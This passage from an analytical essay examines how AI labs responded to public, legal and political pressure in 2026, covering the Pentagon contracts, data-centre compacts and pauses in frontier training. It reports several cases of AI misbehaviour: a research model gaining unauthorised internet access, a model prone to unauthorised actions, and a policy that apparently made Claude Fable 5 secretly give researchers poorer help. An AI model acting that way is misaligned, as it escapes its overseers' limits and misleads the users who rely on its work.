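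A teenager can get around the controls by unlinking the account, although the parent is notified, or by opening another one. Florida still sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", which makes the earlier concession part of its defence. If the states win court orders, OpenAI will be making any further changes to comply with the law rather than as concessions to public pressure.

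### OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon

In early 2026, many users and employees objected to a military contract that OpenAI had signed just after Anthropic lost its own. The US Defense Department had given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. The department later demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

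On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage American systems. That night OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans' removals of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% the next day. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI had also signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits. Many worked at Google, which had dropped its own pledge against weapons work a year earlier.

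OpenAI said its agreement already ruled out the uses people feared. *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists three: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI planned to enforce these limits partly by keeping control of its safety systems, providing its models only through the cloud, and involving its own staff with security clearance. But the agreement also let the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes, and critics doubted that existing law would prevent surveillance.

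On 2 March Altman announced new wording and admitted that the original deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The Pentagon agreed not to intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sources. The department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a further agreement to use it.

OpenAI had been willing to sign without these terms three days earlier, so this was a concession. The terms still leave room for surveillance. An agency could collect Americans' messages incidentally while watching foreigners, use the model to analyse them, and argue that it had not intentionally spied on anyone at home. The terms also cover "personal or identifiable" information without defining it, which could leave out records with the names removed, even if an AI system could easily work out whose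 they were. Some staff remained dissatisfied. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned on 7 March, saying that the questions of surveillance and autonomous weapons had deserved more deliberation.

The new terms did OpenAI little harm, because the Pentagon accepted them and the contract survived. OpenAI's rivals didn't have to match them, and xAI had agreed to allow any lawful use, so the Pentagon could turn to xAI for work that OpenAI refused. But OpenAI had already said it did not want that work, so it gave up almost no business by amending the contract. It could have lost far more, in subscribers and staff, by refusing to change it.

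### Anthropic's refusal

In this dispute, Anthropic was resisting the government's demand to change the two restrictions, which it already had before the public took an interest, rather than conceding to activists. The episode is included alongside OpenAI's concession because it shows what a lab was prepared to lose to keep a safeguard that a competitor did not have to match.

Anthropic stood to lose its $200 million contract, its other federal work, and sales to defence contractors that could no longer use Claude for Pentagon work. Its finance chief told a court that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The company was seeking an emergency order at the time, so it had reason to stress the damage.

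Anthropic kept growing despite the feared losses. In April it said its sales were running at more than $30 billion a year, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. The full value of the Pentagon contract was less than 1% of that. These figures show that Anthropic could afford the refusal. They don't show that refusing made up for any money it lost, because much of the growth came from businesses buying coding tools.

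The early court rulings were mixed. Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order and one of the designations. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which she called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The two rulings, neither of them final, left Anthropic free to work with civilian agencies but shut out of Pentagon contracts.

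The broad competitive view does not easily explain this refusal, since accepting the government's terms would have cost Anthropic little money and kept a customer that OpenAI was ready to take. Conviction is a better explanation. Anthropic may also have feared that staff would leave if it agreed, since many had joined because of its reputation for caution. The rush of new users is a weaker explanation, because Anthropic could not have relied on it when it refused.

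### Researchers and Claude Fable 5

Three months later, after researchers complained that an Anthropic policy sabotaged their work, the company told Wired that it was walking the policy back. The policy had "discreetly hamstrung" researchers who used Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, to create competing AI models, according to Dent (2026) in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. Dent called the episode awkward for a company that prides itself on its close work with academics.

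The secrecy made the policy worse than an ordinary restriction. A researcher can switch to another model if the first openly refuses a task, but one who unknowingly gets poorer help may blame the idea being tested. For example, if a model wrote worse code for one of two AI training methods, the researcher could reject the better method and publish a false result. Other customers might also start to wonder whether their results had been secretly degraded.

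Researchers could not force Anthropic to change the policy, but they could damage its reputation among the people who buy and recommend its models. Anthropic could address the complaint about secrecy by making any restriction visible, which would barely weaken its competitive position. Letting competitors use Fable 5 without restriction would weaken it more, because they could use the model to catch up. Anthropic's commercial terms still forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models, but a contract is harder to enforce than a restriction inside the model.

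This makes the June retreat the most likely of the five changes to have helped rivals. It also followed the weakest pressure, which came from a specialised group with no legal power. But any benefit to rivals would depend on how much the secret restriction had slowed them down, and they could already use models from OpenAI and Google for the same work.

### Voters and data centres

Every frontier lab needs data centres to train and run its models. These need land, permits and a great deal of electricity, which gives local voters a power over AI companies that few users have. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres and went against the industry on all but one, according to a Ballotpedia count reported in *OpenAI launches campaign to win public support for data centers* (Mullick, 2026). CNBC also counted 41 measures, spread over 10 states. Some banned new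 data centres, while others paused or restricted them.

Mullick reports that Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Georgia and Ohio with candidates who had promised to pause permits for new data centres and regulate construction more strictly. The party also won both houses of Congress. Shares in data-centre operators and power companies fell the next day.

OpenAI published its National Community Compact on 5 November, two days after the vote. The main promises, which Slashdot's *OpenAI Responds to US Midterm Elections With New Commitment to Communities* (2026) quotes from the company's announcement, are to:

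- pay the full cost of the electricity its sites use and the infrastructure they need;
- provide financial guarantees before major spending begins, in case it delays, shrinks or cancels a project;
- stop using non-disclosure agreements with public officials, apart from "narrow protections" for security and business secrets;
- publish each site's water and electricity use, its construction plans and independent noise studies;
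- report every year on its progress and invest in priorities that residents help to choose.

The financial guarantees cover the risk that a developer cancels a project, which a promise to pay electricity bills does not. Suppose a utility spends $500 million on power lines for a new campus that the developer then cancels. If the utility recovers that money from 500,000 other customers, each pays $1,000 for unneeded lines. A guarantee would make the developer pay instead.

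OpenAI said that it had been working on these policies since August. That is believable, since it released a detailed set of proposals for lawmakers on the same day. It had made the promise on electricity even earlier, in January, when *Stargate Community* (2026) committed it to "paying our own way on energy" at Stargate, its programme of American data centres. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says It Will Pay for Energy Upgrades at Stargate Sites* (2026) noted that Microsoft had made a similar promise first and that many details of both were unclear.

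The votes can't have caused promises that OpenAI had already made or drafted. But residents had been complaining about bills, water and secrecy for months, and a company can respond to a vote it expects to lose. Baron's model of companies that change course to head off a campaign fits this case well. The election probably affected the timing and tone of the announcement. The new promises on secrecy and financial guarantees look more like concessions than the repeated promise on electricity does.

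### What the compact leaves out

The national compact covers only future sites that OpenAI "owns and operates", but OpenAI has mostly used other companies' buildings. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers so it took control of hardware* reported that the company owned no data centres at the time. Its planned site in Pike County, Ohio, would not qualify either, because OpenAI (2026) said in August that SB Energy would build, own and operate the site and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. The site would have about 8 gigawatts of capacity, four-fifths of OpenAI's original target for all of Stargate by 2029.

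Residents of Pike County, Ohio, have some protection, because OpenAI has promised the state a separate compact and SB Energy is due to pay for the grid upgrades there. The November compact is more detailed than the January pledge but covers fewer places, since the pledge applied to every Stargate site, whoever owned it.

The ban on secrecy agreements also has a large exception for "proprietary or competitively sensitive information". A developer could argue that this covers a site's eventual size or the chips it will use, both of which residents may want to know. OpenAI's promise to publish construction plans and electricity use limits that argument, but it promises the plans and noise studies only before operations begin, which could be after the building is finished. It also says it will consult residents early enough for them to influence its plans. What that means in practice will become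 clear only from each local compact.

### The cost of being a good neighbour

Some of the compact's costs are small for a company of OpenAI's size. OpenAI is paying $4.8 million for free school meals for all 14,000 students in Effingham County, Georgia, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026). That is about $340 a student. In Ohio, it has promised $40 million for a community fund.

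Electricity could cost much more. A campus that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, so every extra $10 per megawatt-hour would add about $88 million to its annual bill. OpenAI has also agreed to let Georgia Power cut supplies to the Effingham County site by up to 1,000 megawatts when demand is high. If the utility made the full cut for 50 hours a year, OpenAI would lose that capacity about 0.6% of the time. Losing a site or waiting a year for a permit would usually be far worse, because the computers for a one-gigawatt campus cost tens of billions of dollars.

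OpenAI had more reason to worry about the votes than Google or Meta, which already own many data centres and could keep using them if towns stopped approving new ones. OpenAI's plans depend heavily on sites that have not been built. If the compact persuades some towns to accept those sites, it will help OpenAI compete.

OpenAI's rivals have made similar promises about electricity. Anthropic did so in February, and Google promised on the day of OpenAI's announcement to cover the power costs of a $17 billion data centre in Wyoming, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*. These pledges remove most of the competitive disadvantage of paying for power, at least among the companies that keep them. They do less to offset the disadvantage of OpenAI's promise on secrecy, but that promise exempts competitively sensitive information, which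 covers what a rival would most want to know.

OpenAI also asked lawmakers to make all developers pay their electricity costs and to limit secrecy agreements across the industry. The competitive view would predict this, because a law would bind rivals that had promised nothing. The forestalling view explains it equally well, because the new governors of Texas and Georgia had called for a pause in data-centre development (Gil, 2026, *OpenAI Is Changing Its Tune on Data Centers Following Electoral Wipeout*), and rules about bills and transparency would burden OpenAI much less than a pause.

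### Revenue and competitive position

The table sets the five changes beside Anthropic's refusal. The costs are judgements about their likely size, since neither company has published figures.

| Decision | Revenue and direct costs | Competitive cost | Did rivals' conduct reduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restores GPT-4o | Some computing power, but it kept subscribers | None | There was nothing to reduce |
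| OpenAI protects teenagers | Engineering work and some lost use | Small | Yes, and a state law helped |
| OpenAI amends its Pentagon contract | Little, since the contract survived | Very small | No, since xAI allowed wider uses |
| Anthropic withdraws its Fable 5 policy | Little | Possibly significant | Only in that rivals' models were an alternative |
| OpenAI issues its community compact | Higher power bills and local spending | Small | Yes, on electricity |
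| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms (not a concession) | A contract worth up to $200 million, and other defence sales | Real, since OpenAI took its place | No, rivals increased it |

None of the five changes clearly reduced a lab's revenue by much. Restoring GPT-4o and amending the Pentagon contract probably protected revenue, because customers were already leaving. The community compact and the protections for teenagers have continuing costs, but lawsuits or public votes could have cost OpenAI more.

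Whether rivals made the same concessions mattered less than the competitive view suggests. When they did, labs were at less of a disadvantage for protecting teenagers and paying for electricity, but OpenAI promised parental controls before Meta announced its own. Unlike the chain-store managers in Austin, OpenAI did not wait for its rivals to join it, probably because the lawsuit threatened it in particular and its rivals could gain little from the controls.

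## Would a lab slow its frontier work? Demands for a pause, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI could restore an old chatbot or pay for a town's power lines without delaying its next model. A demand to stop training is harder to meet, because rivals can use the time to catch up. From 2023 to 2025 the labs turned down every prominent public demand of this kind. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their frontier work, but neither stopped all of it or said that campaigners had persuaded it to act.

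### Three years of refusals

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted a pause that included all the main developers and that outsiders could verify, and they called on governments to impose one if the labs didn't act quickly. Tens of thousands of people eventually signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Musk, who was setting up xAI at the time, but no lab stopped.

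That April, Altman replied that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He also said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. If so, promising not to train a stronger model for six months would have barely changed OpenAI's plans. But the promise would have prevented the company from responding with a stronger model if Google had suddenly moved ahead, and it would have set a precedent for the next demand.

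Amodei gave another reason for rejecting the idea in his September 2026 essay, writing that a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to much effect, so he thought studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On this account, the refusal reflected doubt about what a pause could achieve rather than fear of falling behind. Amodei wrote this three years later, when he had a change of mind to explain, but he may well have been right about those models. He was also aware of commercial pressure, and once told an interviewer that he had trillions of dollars of capital lined up against him after proposing even slight restraint.

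The letter does not fit easily with the view that labs will make any concession their rivals cannot exploit. The signatories asked all the labs to stop together, and none would have lost ground to the others if all had complied. But nobody could check that a lab had stopped, or punish one that carried on in secret. The signatories also had very little leverage over the labs.

Later campaigners had no more success, and no lab is known to have changed its training plans in response to them. PauseAI held protests in several countries to demand a treaty that would halt the training of the most powerful models. Stop AI, a more confrontational American group, wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence. Its members blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and police arrested several of them. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute began collecting signatures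 for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that development was safe and the public supported it.

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi began one outside Google DeepMind's in London. Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop racing to build more powerful AI. Trazzi asked only that Google DeepMind say publicly that it would stop releasing new frontier models if the other leading labs agreed to do the same. Neither lab accepted, and both men had ended their strikes by early October.

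Google would have given up almost nothing by granting Trazzi's request, because the promise would have had no effect until its rivals made it too. That was not enough to win the concession when nobody could seriously hurt Google for refusing, and the same was true of its refusal to name the testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In January 2026 an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in Davos asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, and he said he thought so. That was close to the statement Trazzi had wanted, but there is no evidence that the hunger strike led to it. His answer also committed Google to nothing for the time being, because the condition included every country.

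### A petition the bosses signed

In June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI could soon start to improve itself, and suggested "a global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Anthropic said all the leading labs would have to take part and be able to show that they had slowed down. It loosely modeled the idea on the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he didn't think this was a genuine call to slow down.

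The staff statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed in July and lists 1,171 signatories. They wanted the US government to support an international effort on pacing, and did not ask any lab to stop or postpone anything.

Many of the most prominent signatories ran the labs or their research, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. Because executives signed alongside their researchers, the petition was hardly a threat from staff to management. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, went a little further in a personal comment, saying he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government got involved.

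Critics accused the signatories of regulatory capture, virtue signalling and naivety about China, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). They also said the industry could stop its own work without the US government's help. All these criticisms have merit, according to the newsletter. However, a lab acting alone cannot stop its rivals' work.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic wrote at the start of September that some of its senior leaders and many employees had signed the statement, and that it would soon say how it intended to contribute to coordination on pacing. This is the clearest sign that the statement influenced a lab, although Anthropic's chief executive had also signed it.

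### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had started to slow some of its work by then. After the breach in July, Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare for new capabilities, according to Axios. The company's first measures were narrower than his remark suggests. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. The company soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the other jobs one by one.

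A second reason to slow down came on 7 August, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. A model at that level can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its own safety framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This is close to what the companies had promised in Seoul. Although the frameworks had looked weak on paper, a lab found a possible danger under its own rules and held back some work.

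OpenAI gave more detail on 18 August. For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many jobs involving Astra were also waiting for more secure computer systems, and OpenAI was moving safety research to those systems first. Smaller training runs and tests continued, as did other research and work on customer products, Fortune (2026) reported.

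OpenAI said the new security rules had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The only figure it gave was an increase of about 20% in the computing power needed for work covered by a system that monitors models during training and testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that the company would not pass this cost on to customers.

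Monitoring continues to use computing power after a pause ends. If a quarter of a lab's research computing needed monitoring, the lab would need 5% more computing power to do the same research. If it couldn't get more, it would do about 5% less research, losing the equivalent of 17 days' work over a year. That is slightly more than it would lose by pausing all research for two weeks. OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its research computing needs monitoring, and monitoring may save time if it catches faults early.

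The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. It began after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its newest models, evaluating them and running them with tools, while ChatGPT and the service it sells to developers ran as usual, Beijing Business Today (2026) reported. OpenAI also abandoned the training run in which the incident happened and planned to start a new one with stronger alignment measures. The resulting delay was probably longer than the 11-day pause, because OpenAI lost at least some of the work already done.

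During this pause OpenAI also delayed a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised security concerns, according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent at its tasks but needed to be less prone to unauthorised behaviour. The same day, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

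When training resumed, OpenAI kept frontier runs off the live internet, and it now has a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The pauses led to lasting changes in how OpenAI trains models, but the company did not agree to slow later training.

### Four chief executives endorse pacing

In the days between OpenAI's two pauses, the leaders of four rival labs publicly supported slowing down. On 9 September, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quoted the view that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped the stakes. Two days later, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had told a staff meeting about possibly coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. Amodei published his first essay on 12 September, and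 Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed pacing the same day.

In the essay, Amodei proposed something more modest than a pause, asking labs to take enough time to align and protect their models and outsiders to confirm that they had. He said he had changed his mind because AI was now speeding up the development of the next generation of AI, and because he thought every lab should act as if July's breach had been its own. He believed that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if labs used the time for alignment research.

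Anthropic promised unilaterally to admit embedded evaluators. The rest of his plan depended on labs in democratic countries agreeing to common limits and on governments reaching an agreement with authoritarian states.

The principle the four men endorsed therefore let each lab carry on until the others agreed to slow down. Neither Google nor SpaceXAI appears to have announced a training pause that autumn, as one would expect if labs protect their competitive position. But OpenAI had already stopped some work in August, while The Next Web was reporting that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. OpenAI did not wait for its closest rival, probably because it was more worried about another breach than about losing two weeks.

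### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's position shifted within about a fortnight, and by 2 September it had announced temporary changes to its pace. Beijing Business Today reported that it moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability teams, froze the settings of some reinforcement learning environments and suspended non-essential training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune that this was a good first step, but he wanted predictable, verifiable pacing at every frontier lab rather than each company deciding for itself when to slow down.

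Amodei disclosed the longer delay on 30 November in his second essay. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said he would extend the delay if necessary. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It continued smaller-scale research and kept selling its existing models.

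Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei presented this as an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Because the rule covers only capabilities research, staff can presumably use the new model for safety research during the wait.

The wait may set Anthropic back less than it seems to, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. If the new model would make them 20% faster, 14 days of work with the old model equals just under 12 days with the new one, so the lab loses a little over two days. The loss grows as models do more of the research. If a new model doubled the speed of the work, the lab would lose seven days under the same rule.

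RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post about the essay, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety. For a lab that competes on research talent, this could matter more than the delay, provided the researchers stay in their new roles.

| Period in 2026 | Lab | What stopped or waited | What continued |
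|---|---|---|---|
| From July | OpenAI | Research jobs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | Jobs that passed a security review |
| Two weeks, disclosed on 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs, tests and customer products |
| August onwards | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many Astra jobs | Astra jobs that met the new security rules |
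| By September | Anthropic | Non-essential training and changes to some training environments | Essential training |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its newest models, and their use with tools | ChatGPT and services for developers |
| Late September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sale of earlier models |
| November to January, or longer | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research and sale of existing models |
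| From November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models, and for 14 days their use in capabilities research | Safety research |

### Pressure, accidents or conviction

OpenAI's account of its pauses fits their timing. OpenAI stopped some work immediately after the July breach, too soon for a political campaign to have had much effect, and its second pause began on the day of another incident. Its safety framework also required it to slow down over Astra. These were reasons enough to stop, so the pauses probably do not count as concessions.

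Outsiders were still pressing OpenAI. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* linked the August slowdown to Sanders's threat of Senate action, and Siddiqui mentioned resignations and former researchers' warnings as background to Altman's interest in a joint pause. This pressure may explain why OpenAI described its pauses so openly, since it could have stopped a training run without telling anyone.

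Siddiqui also reported that Astra was using so much computing power that OpenAI had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which costs $200 a month. There is no evidence that OpenAI paused training because of this shortage, but it may have made the pauses easier to accept, since OpenAI could have used the freed computers to serve customers.

Anthropic's delay is harder to explain because Amodei said no incident or suspected incident prompted it. Berkowitz had linked the industry's sudden interest in restraint in September to the approaching election and the threat of a crackdown. The Democrats then won both houses of Congress on 3 November. When Amodei announced the delay four weeks later, Lotz noted that power would soon shift in Washington and that calls for new restrictions on AI were growing.

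That sequence is consistent with political pressure but does not prove that the pressure caused the delay. Amodei had been publicly arguing for pacing since September, so his own convictions could explain the timing just as well, as could pressure from the hundreds of employees who had signed the July statement. The sequence does count against the idea that Anthropic was only responding to the new Congress, because the company had endorsed coordination in June and changed its pace by early September, before anyone knew who would win.

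Archimedes, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether the delay was real. Labs alternate between pretraining a model and refining it, so Anthropic could have finished one round of pretraining and described the usual gap before the next as a sacrifice. Jacob Young replied that someone inside would probably expose such a trick. That is a fair point, but a whistleblower could do so only if there had been a clear plan to start in November. A dated schedule from before the election would settle much of the argument.

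One suspicious reader noticed that the six weeks end at about the time the new Congress takes office. But a lab that mainly wanted to impress Congress would have done better to choose a longer delay, so that it was still in effect when the new members arrived. There would be stronger grounds for suspicion if Anthropic resumed training in January without explaining how its security had improved.

The delay may therefore have been a concession. But nobody is known to have made a specific threat that the delay removed, so it is weak evidence for the leverage view. It also doesn't clearly show that Anthropic acted from conviction, because the company had good reason to expect tougher regulation if it did nothing.

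### Why six weeks may also be three days

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the American labs are so close together. But in Lifland's reaction to the essay for the AI Futures Project, the group's forecasters modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

The two figures measure different things. Amodei was describing how late one company will start one stage of training. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing by the date when anyone in a given jurisdiction develops AI above a chosen capability level. A lab can lose six weeks on a model without delaying that date by six weeks.

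First, the lab's researchers can use the delay to run smaller experiments and improve their methods, and its computers can do other work. The next model will arrive late, but it should be somewhat better than it would have been in November. Second, the lab's rivals keep working during the delay. Once one of them reaches the dangerous level, the size of the careful lab's lag no longer affects this measure.

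Suppose the six weeks set Anthropic back ten days, after allowing for what its researchers learn in the meantime. The date when anyone first reaches the dangerous level is then delayed by ten days or by the length of Anthropic's lead, whichever is shorter.

| Without the delay, who would get there first? | Loss to Anthropic | Postponement of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 60 days ahead | 10 days | 10 days |
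| Anthropic, 3 days ahead | 10 days | 3 days |
| A rival | 10 days | None |

If the three cases are equally likely, the median postponement is three days. These figures are invented and don't come from the AI Futures Project's model, but they show how a real sacrifice by one company can do little to slow the field. The second row is the worst for a careful lab, because it gives up first place to gain the public three days.

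Anthropic's commercial loss is also uncertain. Some customers could switch to OpenAI or Google because of the delay, but most could keep using the existing versions of Claude. If sales fell by 5% during a six-week gap, Anthropic would lose about $170 million, based on April's sales rate of about $30 billion a year. It would lose far more if large customers signed long contracts with a rival during the gap. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks before it announced the delay, so the announcement came too late to affect its IPO price.

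OpenAI's pauses made Anthropic's delay less risky. OpenAI paused for two weeks in August and 11 days in September, about three and a half weeks in total, and its largest run was on hold for longer. RogerDearnaley thought safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much as Anthropic's delay. He also suspected that the American labs were less afraid of Chinese competitors than before, because the American labs had made it harder to train models on their outputs. Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei that the United States was far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

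Losing six weeks is therefore best seen as a moderate competitive disadvantage that Anthropic accepted when its nearest rival had also lost time. It is more than any campaigner had obtained from a lab before 2026, but still well short of what the signatories of the 2023 letter wanted. Amodei continues to call stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI made a similar argument that labs should move together. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each agreed threshold, though OpenAI left the exact thresholds open. According to AI-Today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI said that its own pause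 had hurt it competitively and that a lab which holds back alone can lose ground. It offered to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, had changed over time. This would give competitors some information about its progress, but it would also help outsiders tell whether a lab had slowed down.

### Letting evaluators in

Embedded evaluators could make a lab's claim that it has paused easier to believe. They would check whether the lab keeps its promises, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. With enough access, they could answer Archimedes's question about whether Anthropic had planned to start pretraining in November.

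Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by the end of November. OpenAI announced its own pilot on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire examine OpenAI's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems.

OpenAI had three possible reasons for its pilot, any of which would have been enough. It may have been following Anthropic, which had made its promise two months earlier, and Amodei says good practices should spread this way. In those two months OpenAI had also signed the White House accord, which called for outside auditors or evaluators. And it needed to restore trust after its incidents. Anthropic's promise was more plausibly voluntary, though Adler had called for verifiable pacing ten days before it.

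Both labs give up some secrecy by letting evaluators in, but this need not help a rival. OpenAI's assessors work in a secure environment on its premises, and its rules cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The cooling-off periods presumably restrict job moves, which would partly address Karpf's fear that evaluators will end up applying for jobs at the company they are supposed to check, but not his objection that the company chooses whom to let in.

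Control over publication is the most important detail. OpenAI's rules include periods for "responsible disclosure", a computer security practice in which someone who finds a flaw tells the company first and waits for a fix before telling the public. This is sensible for a hole in a lab's defences, but it makes less sense for a finding that a lab broke a promise, because the lab may be able to fix the problem without the public ever learning of it.

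A lab that promises to pause a training run has a strong reason to keep its word if an evaluator can publish evidence of a violation after 30 days, even if the lab objects. If the lab can extend the wait or remove passages for commercial reasons, it can weaken this check whenever the findings are damaging. An evaluator might also soften a report to keep its access, even if the contract gives the lab no power over the text. OpenAI's protocols include rules for settling disputes, but such rules will help only if someone other than the lab makes the final decision.

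### The lawsuit over slowing down together

A joint slowdown could be illegal, and the lawsuit filed in September 2026 accuses four labs of already agreeing to one. The case is unlikely to have got far by December, since competition suits usually take many months to reach a first ruling on whether they can go ahead.

The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement. American law generally allows companies to do the same thing at the same time if each decides independently, and much in the public record suggests that they did. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped different kinds of work, in different months, for their own reasons. But four chief executives endorsed pacing on the same day, just after reports that Altman had discussed a joint pause. Supporting a future agreement is not the same as making one, though private messages between the companies could show that they had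 made one.

Even a weak lawsuit can make labs more cautious about talking to each other. A private deal to slow down would expose them to claims from their customers, whereas a law that limited every lab's pace would protect them from such claims. For now, the safest way for a lab to slow down is to decide to do so alone, but this is also when its rivals gain the most from its restraint.

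## Do concessions last when rivals do not match them?

A lab that makes a concession alone gives up something its rivals keep. The pauses and delays of 2026 are too recent to show how long a lab will accept that. An older case is Google's pledge against weapons work, which employees won in 2018. Google's main competitors in cloud computing never matched it, and the company withdrew it in 2025.

### Google and Project Maven

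In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. After the contract became public in March 2018, more than 4,600 employees signed a petition against it and at least 13 resigned, according to Firstpost's *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven*. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019 (Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018)). Google therefore completed the work it had agreed to do, and The Intercept (2018) reported that the company had not ruled out other military AI contracts.

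Later that month Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, published a list of AI applications that the company would "not pursue". Computer Weekly's *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons* reports that the list covered weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. Google also ruled out surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The list was narrower than many of the protesters wanted. Google could still sell the armed forces software for cybersecurity or recruitment, and it could have argued that software for sorting drone footage was not a weapon.

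The contract was worth only about $15 million to Google, according to leaked emails, but its sales staff expected the programme to grow to $250 million a year, which was still less than 0.2% of Google's 2018 revenue. In October 2018 Google also withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its new principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, so it might have lost anyway.

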